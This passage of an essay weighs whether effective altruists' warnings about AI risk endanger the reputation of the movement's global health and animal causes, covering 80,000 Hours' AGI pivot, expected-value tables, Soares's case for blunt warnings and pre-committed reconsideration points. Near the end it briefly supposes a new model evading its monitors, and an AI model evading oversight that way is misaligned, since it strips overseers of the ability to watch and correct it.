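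By the Columbia account, though, nearly everyone who became highly involved ended up prioritising AI safety, so global health might keep more of its recruits if they never went to an AI retreat. But it would miss out on donations from people who made their money in AI and learned about bed nets through effective altruists. FTX cost GiveWell at most about $21 million from new donors in 2023, and Coefficient Giving's commitment for 2026 alone is nearly fifty times as large. Malaria charities would be unwise to give up their connections to AI-minded donors to avoid a loss the size of GiveWell's, but they can keep a donor without operating under the same name.

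### Who needs protection from whom?

People who work on AI may want distance from effective altruism just as much as malaria charities want distance from AI. The public first heard of Jacob Coxon's resignation as a story about an alarmed Anthropic programmer. Within a week, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) described him as a long-time believer in AI doom with an effective altruist network behind him. Goertzel, who also works on AGI, thought Coxon's fear was sincere but used the connection to argue that the public had misunderstood the warning. Smith writes that Coefficient Giving's ties to the movement put it years ahead on AI safety but also made it a target for people in the industry who think safety fears are overstated.

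Separate reputations would help AI researchers in such disputes, because opponents would find it harder to dismiss a technical argument by pointing to FTX or shrimp welfare. But the researchers would lose the legitimacy that the New York organiser thinks global health provides. Charities would be safer from a failed AI warning, but they would get less of the credit if the warnings seemed justified. Dylan Matthews came to trust effective altruists more because of AI, and that trust could help a charity recommendation too.

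For an observer who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the possible gain and loss balance exactly when each is weighted by its probability. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 70% chance that the movement's method is sound. Effective altruists make a forecast about AI that has a 60% chance of coming true if the method is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't, so the observer gives it a 51% chance overall. If it comes true, trust in the method rises to 82%, and if it doesn't, trust falls to 57%. With the figures used earlier for a charity that has no independent trials behind it, belief in the recommendation would rise from 78% to 83% or fall to 73%.

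For such an observer, keeping the causes apart makes the charity's reputation steadier but no better on average. That steadiness is worth having if a five-point loss does more harm than a five-point gain does good, as it would for a small charity that couldn't survive a bad year, or if the audience notices failures more than successes. Groups could therefore reasonably disagree about separation. A charity with many cautious donors and strong evidence of its own has little to gain from the AI cause's successes. A group working on insect welfare, which needs people to take unusual reasoning seriously, might prefer to stay associated with AI despite the risk.

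A charity can choose its own name and funders, but nobody can decide who speaks as an effective altruist, because anyone may use the term. MacAskill complained in *Decision making and decentralisation in EA* that the movement had the "worst of both worlds", since it looked to some people like a single entity but lacked the coordination of one. The Centre for Effective Altruism can't stop one forecaster from warning of catastrophe in the movement's name, or a journalist from attributing another's warning to effective altruists when that forecaster never mentioned them.

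## Should the risk to other causes change what the movement says or does about AI?

80,000 Hours faced this question publicly when Bowerman (2025) announced its new strategy on the movement's online forum, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Håkon Harnes replied the same day that going all in on AI could hurt 80,000 Hours' credibility for years if AI levelled off at "impressive but clearly non-transformative capabilities". Harnes asked whether a spin-off for AI careers would better protect the trust that 80,000 Hours had earned over a decade of advising on many causes.

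Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, agreed that this was a worry. She said 80,000 Hours would tell readers that a career plan that depends on fast AI progress is a bet that could turn out to be wrong. If progress was slow, the organisation's reputation might suffer, but Koehler thought this outcome would "probably be worse for our impact, but better for the world". Even then, she expected to feel good about having stated uncertain views openly.

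Most people would gladly accept a damaged reputation if it made the decade safe, but the decade's safety doesn't depend on what people think of 80,000 Hours. The damage would be a separate loss, even if the decade went well. Koehler's answer doesn't explain why a malaria charity should lose donors through the shared name because of a risk that only 80,000 Hours chose to take. The answer also fits a stall in AI progress better than it fits powerful AI that has done no great harm yet. In the second case, 80,000 Hours could lose its credibility while the danger was still growing.

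Siebe Rozendal suspected that worry about reputation had been holding back the movement's work on AI, and asked about the credit for "correctly calling the biggest cause ever". Some people have already given such credit. Dylan Matthews trusts the AI safety community more because of its forecasts. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) called a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo "frighteningly accurate". In a comment on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a former Giving What We Can researcher who had been sceptical of 80,000 Hours' turn towards AI now thinks much of that scepticism was wrong.

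But these people all knew the movement well, and they gave credit for forecasts of AI progress, not of disaster. None of them reports giving more to bed nets as a result. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to give credit for predicting it.

Chana Messinger, then new to 80,000 Hours, expected to "eat non-zero crow" if AI progress levelled off, but she did not want to obscure the staff's beliefs to protect their reputation. The AI researcher Neel Nanda also thought it better to be honest about where the advice led than merely to appear open. A commenter called Jason partly disagreed, pointing out that most therapists try not to let their own opinions show and nobody thinks them dishonest for it. An adviser can believe that AI matters most and still help a client who wants to work on something else.

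Harnes had not asked anyone to hide anything, and a separate AI careers service could say exactly what its staff believed and who had founded it. Koehler leaned weakly against even a separate website because the shift felt urgent, and building a site and finding an audience would take time. That is a good reason if AGI is two years away, but a weaker one if it is ten. By choosing speed, 80,000 Hours left other causes exposed to some of the harm from a wrong forecast.

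Jason also suggested that an organisation has a stronger duty to share what it runs with people who have other priorities if only one group can sensibly run it, as with the movement's forum. He thought 80,000 Hours was free to specialise because Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers also offer career advice. The name "effective altruism" looks more like the forum, because there is only one. Anyone who warns of catastrophe under that name is using something that belongs partly to people who work on malaria and hen welfare.

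### What the association has to be worth

Suppose the movement's other causes together produce 100 units of value, and the AI warnings have a 70% chance of appearing to fail and a 30% chance of being vindicated. If apparent failure would reduce the value of those causes by 10% and vindication would raise it by 10%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 units. Public association with the warnings is then worthwhile only if it does more than 4 units of good in some other way, most obviously by making AI safer.

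Nobody has measured either of the 10% figures, and the answer depends on them:

| Loss if the warnings appear to fail | Gain if they are vindicated | Expected change, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −4.0 |
| 10% | None | −7.0 |
| 20% | 5% | −12.5 |
| 3% | 3% | −1.2 |
| 3% | 10% | +0.9 |
| 10% | 23% | About 0 |

In the last row, the audience revises its trust by Bayes' rule and already gives the warnings a 70% chance of failing, so the possible gain and loss cancel out on average. Setting both at 10% assumes that people punish a failure more than they reward a success, or that failure will surprise them more than it should. Either assumption is plausible, but the whole expected loss comes from it.

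The FTX collapse provides a rough check on the size of the loss. GiveWell's loss of money from new donors in 2023 was at most about 3.5% of the total it raised in 2022. A 10% loss therefore looks pessimistic for a charity known by its own name, though not for EA Funds, whose donations fell by 23%. There is no comparable figure for the gain.

The calculation also ignores that the value of the other causes probably depends on how AI turns out. One commenter replied to Matthews that malaria nets look much less valuable if AI kills everyone within a few years, and that a pledge to stop caging hens is worth almost nothing if humanity ends before the company has to honour it. A sceptic agreed and added that today's choices would also matter little if AI quickly ended poverty. Work on global health and animals matters most if the next few decades fall between those extremes, which is also when the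 warnings are most likely to look foolish.

Suppose, then, that the other causes produce 115 units if the warnings appear to fail and 65 if they are vindicated. The average is still 100, but the expected loss grows from 4 units to 6.1. The strongest reason to doubt Koehler's answer is that the movement would lose its reputation when that reputation mattered most to its other work.

The good that the warnings might do has to be weighed against the risk to other causes. GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes in 2025, enough to save roughly 100,000 people at about $4,100 a life. Losing 4% of that money would mean about 4,000 more deaths a year. Lowering the chance that eight billion people die by one in two million would save as many lives in expectation as a one-year loss of funding would cost. If the loss lasted ten years, a reduction of one in 200,000 would be enough to offset it. Anyone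 who thinks that speaking about AI as an effective altruist lowers the risk of extinction even slightly will conclude that effective altruists should continue to do so.

But nobody can observe a change of one in two million, or tell whether it is a decrease or an increase. Another of Matthews's commenters thought early AI safety work might have started the race between AI companies sooner and intensified it by getting the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind interested. Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint about today's warnings, which he thinks attract investment. If the warnings increase the danger, they have no benefit to weigh against the harm to other causes.

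The benefit also has to come from the movement's association with the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano would be just as worried, and as widely heard, if no effective altruist ever spoke about AI again. Much of the possible loss is also beyond anyone's control, because journalists and officials have already linked the movement to AI warnings, and the warnings of autumn 2026 are on record. If three of the four units are at stake whatever the movement does, silence would protect only one.

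Donations from Anthropic's co-founders could matter more than any of this. They had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and a commenter on Matthews's essay estimated that pledge at about $37.8 billion at the valuation of the time. If 1% of that went to global health and animal charities because the co-founders had known effective altruists, those charities would receive $378 million, about 18 times that worst-case loss. However, that money would come through friendships and shared values, and would not require anyone to issue public warnings in the movement's name.

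### Careful words and blunt ones

The most common proposal for limiting the damage is to express uncertainty, as Koehler promised to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in 2023 that people who warn about AI should say plainly that they don't know when the danger will arrive, and should avoid sounding triumphant about winning a public debate they might lose again within five years. The advocate who searched for failed predictions thought forecasters should emphasise their uncertainty, not merely acknowledge it. Experiments support giving a probability, as long as the audience remembers it.

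One of the advocate's readers objected that hedged messages don't produce urgent political action. The reader thought overconfidence damages credibility only among technical experts, and that the general public and policymakers are the people who matter now. The reader put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90% and had noticed that many people will accept a 10% chance of extinction but hardly anyone will accept 90%. The reader expected to be accused of crying wolf if humanity survived, and was willing to take that "reputation hit".

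Someone who believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90% should say so, because saying 10% would mislead people. But a failed 90% warning would damage trust far more than a failed 10% one, and some of that distrust could reach people who never agreed with the estimate. The general public would probably notice the failure too, and charities need the public's trust. After the swine flu pandemic proved milder than expected in France, the general public turned against other vaccines.

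Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a fuller case for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Soares thinks listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so people who seem ashamed of their fears lead others to dismiss those fears. The main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more openly that AI could cause extinction. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it.

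A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that the message had been too timid, because leading politicians were still discussing AI regulation in terms of competition with China and protection for established companies. Soares argues that people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports, and that listeners can sense the mismatch. Soares concedes that both of them saw the same events as support for what they already believed.

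Soares's better evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This surprised even the friend who had worked on SB 1047, who noted that bluntness might work in 2025 and still have failed in 2023. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some serious people will listen to a blunt warning. But nobody showed a hedged version to a similar group for comparison, and the endorsements can't show how those people will feel in 2030 if nothing has happened.

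Separating tone from probability makes the dispute easier to resolve. Soares is asking for courage about what people say, and he admits that apparent arrogance can annoy people. A speaker can say without embarrassment that there is a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone and that no government should tolerate it. That is blunt, and if the speaker believes it, it is also calibrated. Such a statement poses little risk to other causes, and the risk is greater when a speaker privately believes 10% but talks as if disaster were certain.

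Campaigners can also present their proposals as precautions. The advocate recommended saying each time that a rule guards against a possible catastrophe, not a certain one. This would have helped with some of the computing thresholds that now look far too low. But a commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* noted that even a pause passed by elected legislators could do harm, if the AI it stopped would never have become dangerous and would have helped economic growth and medical research. Calling the pause a precaution would do little to console people who had gone without a useful medicine. For rules that impose little burden, such as a duty to report, the framing is accurate. Soares's charge of a mismatch seems too harsh there, because someone who puts the risk at 10% can sensibly begin by finding out more.

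The advocate's most tentative suggestion was to make fewer forecasts. If AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, campaigners can argue for policies that would work in that case without claiming that it will. Giving fewer dates would protect the other causes by reducing the number of visible failures, but the public would know less about when to worry. A reader of *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* also gave a reason to be wary of this approach, saying that people who make only vague predictions start out with no credibility and never earn any.

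80,000 Hours could also broadcast objections to its views on AI. In 2024, about 12 of the 38 episodes on its podcast's main feed focused on AI, and it planned to raise that share to around 80%. A commenter on the new strategy asked it to invite thoughtful sceptics, such as the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, because outsiders might otherwise doubt that the staff understood the case against their views. If the forecasts then failed, listeners would at least remember hearing the objections, and would find it easier to believe that 80,000 Hours had made an honest mistake.

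### Deciding in advance when to think again

80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it would work out which signs would show that its strategy was going wrong, but it set a fairly high bar for changing course. untanglerfish wanted a firmer commitment, with a published threshold for AI investment or a benchmark for AI models to reach by 2030. If investment fell too low or the models fell short, 80,000 Hours would leave "emergency AGI response mode" and return to its broader work. Other charities could plan around such a promise, and a change of course announced years earlier would look less like a retreat.

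The threshold is hard to choose. 80,000 Hours had cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus as evidence that AGI by 2030 was plausible. David Mathers objected that an AI could meet that question's criteria by passing a few tests, including one that involved building a complicated model car, and still be unable to do a job lasting weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy. A promise tied to such a question could keep 80,000 Hours in emergency mode because an AI had passed those tests, even if it still could not do such a job.

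Tying the promise to expert forecasts would be no better. Wiblin (2026) describes how expected timelines shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but by the end of the year were longer than before the models came out. They have since shortened again. An organisation that followed them would have changed its strategy twice in under two years, and its staff would have spent much of that time reorganising.

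untanglerfish's thresholds would also detect only a stall, which now looks like the less likely way for the warnings to fail. A fuller promise would cover the case in which AI becomes very powerful and nothing terrible happens. 80,000 Hours could say now, for example, how far it would lower its estimate of the danger if AI did most of the research at the leading companies for three years without any serious loss of control. It would be harder to agree on what counts as serious than on a level of investment, but easier to agree before an incident than after one.

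In mid-2025, a writer called Valentine posted *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which asks the whole AI safety community to pause and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Investors give the order in advance because it is hard to think clearly while losing money.

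Reputation is not Valentine's main concern. Valentine says the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. That makes sense in a burning house, Valentine argues, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, the people inside will end up exhausted as well as trapped. Valentine also suspects that some of the dread is private pain projected onto the world, and concedes that this would be hard to disprove. Someone who is confident about the danger could reasonably ignore that suspicion. Valentine's practical request to forecasters is easier to defend. If 2028 comes without disaster, people may say that *AI 2027* changed the future by becoming famous, so Valentine wants forecasters to explain beforehand how they would tell that apart from having been wrong.

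The first person to reply said 2028 was a poor choice, because most people with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037 and expected nothing terrible by 2028. Someone else predicted that both sides would claim in 2028 to have been right. A third person partly defended the date, arguing that startling forecasts spread furthest, so the public had heard mostly about 2027 to 2029. People frightened by those forecasts should therefore calm down if the forecasts failed, this person said, regardless of what less publicized forecasters had believed.

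Events have since weakened the objection to 2028 but made Valentine's condition harder to meet. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the start of 2028 will be a fair test of a prominent forecast. But AI has changed so much since mid-2025 that the situation is unlikely to feel the same in 2028, even without a catastrophe. The stop-loss order will therefore probably never take effect if it is read literally. Checking specific forecasts on their stated dates would help other causes more than waiting for a general feeling that nothing has changed.

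### Keeping work going in several causes

A movement that keeps people and money in several causes can continue its other work if it was wrong about AI. In a reply to the "AI bubble" essay, one commenter argued that effective altruism, with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, was too small to spread its resources this way, and that it was reasonable to stake most of them on a 10% chance of transformative AI that hardly anyone else was preparing for. Another commenter answered that work on AI can also take resources from work on other dangers, such as nuclear war, and that transformative AI might arrive much later than this decade, which would give those dangers more time to do harm.

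The movement has since grown richer, and Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations keeps its money well spread across causes. Its attention is less evenly divided. After 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI, the Centre for Effective Altruism repeated that effective altruism "is not AI safety" and that it would keep promoting the movement's principles rather than one cause. But when someone asked the Centre to set up career advice covering every cause, Zachary Robinson replied for the Centre that it lacked the staff and that he hoped others, such as Probably Good, would do it.

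Keeping the movement broad can help AI work too. Romain Barbe found effective altruism through 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that would do some good, and would have skipped a website about AI. Barbe later translated the 80,000 Hours career guide into French, co-founded a group that raises money for effective charities, and came to give more to AI than to anything else. About 30% of people in the movement say they would not have joined if it had not focused on the cause they cared about most. Some of them, like Barbe, will have since changed their minds about which cause matters most.

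An organisation that works on several causes under one name spreads its effort but exposes all of them to the same reputational risk. If 80,000 Hours stayed broad and also issued warnings about AI, each warning would expose its global health advice to that risk. For that reason David Reinstein, a commenter on the new strategy, favoured more obviously AI-focused branding, at least in some places, so that nobody would assume 80,000 Hours was still covering careers in global health and other groups could take over. Narrowing 80,000 Hours may eventually protect the causes it dropped if other groups do take over, but otherwise those causes will have lost an adviser and gained little.

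### Keeping quiet for other people's sake

Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone, and who also raises money for malaria nets, might say nothing about AI to protect the fundraising, a more generous motive than protecting a career. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* raises the concern that many people are keeping similar fears to themselves to avoid using up the movement's credibility before the next danger. One reader thought this was a valid reason for silence as long as audiences overreact to false alarms, but that people should also try to persuade audiences to stop overreacting. Another thought the whole calculation was a mistake, because listeners can judge each person's record for themselves if everyone reports what they believe, and anyone who exaggerates or plays down their beliefs to manage the reaction makes that harder.

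The second reader's rule works well for people whose job is to inform others, such as forecasters and safety researchers, but it asks too much of everybody else. The director of a bed-net charity who shares Christiano's fears has no special knowledge of AI, so repeating them would add very little and could lose donors. Silence seems acceptable in that case. But an engineer who has watched a new model evade its monitors may be the only person willing to report it. Even a noticeable fall in donations for nets would be a poor reason to stay silent, especially since the engineer could report it anonymously. The families who sleep under the nets would also die in an extinction, so they have an interest in the warning as well as the donations.

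If a journalist asks about AI, the charity's director can also avoid giving an opinion without saying anything false, by answering that it is outside the charity's field. But a director who privately expects a catastrophe and says there is nothing to worry about has misled the public. If the truth came out, that would harm the charity more than stating the original opinion would have.

People may also overestimate the risk of speaking up. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests, encouraged to speak their minds about AI, suggested only that it might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. This is one story, from someone who wants people to speak up and was not free to share the details. In the same essay, Soares reports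 that several members of Congress praised the book in private but that none had yet been willing to endorse it in public.
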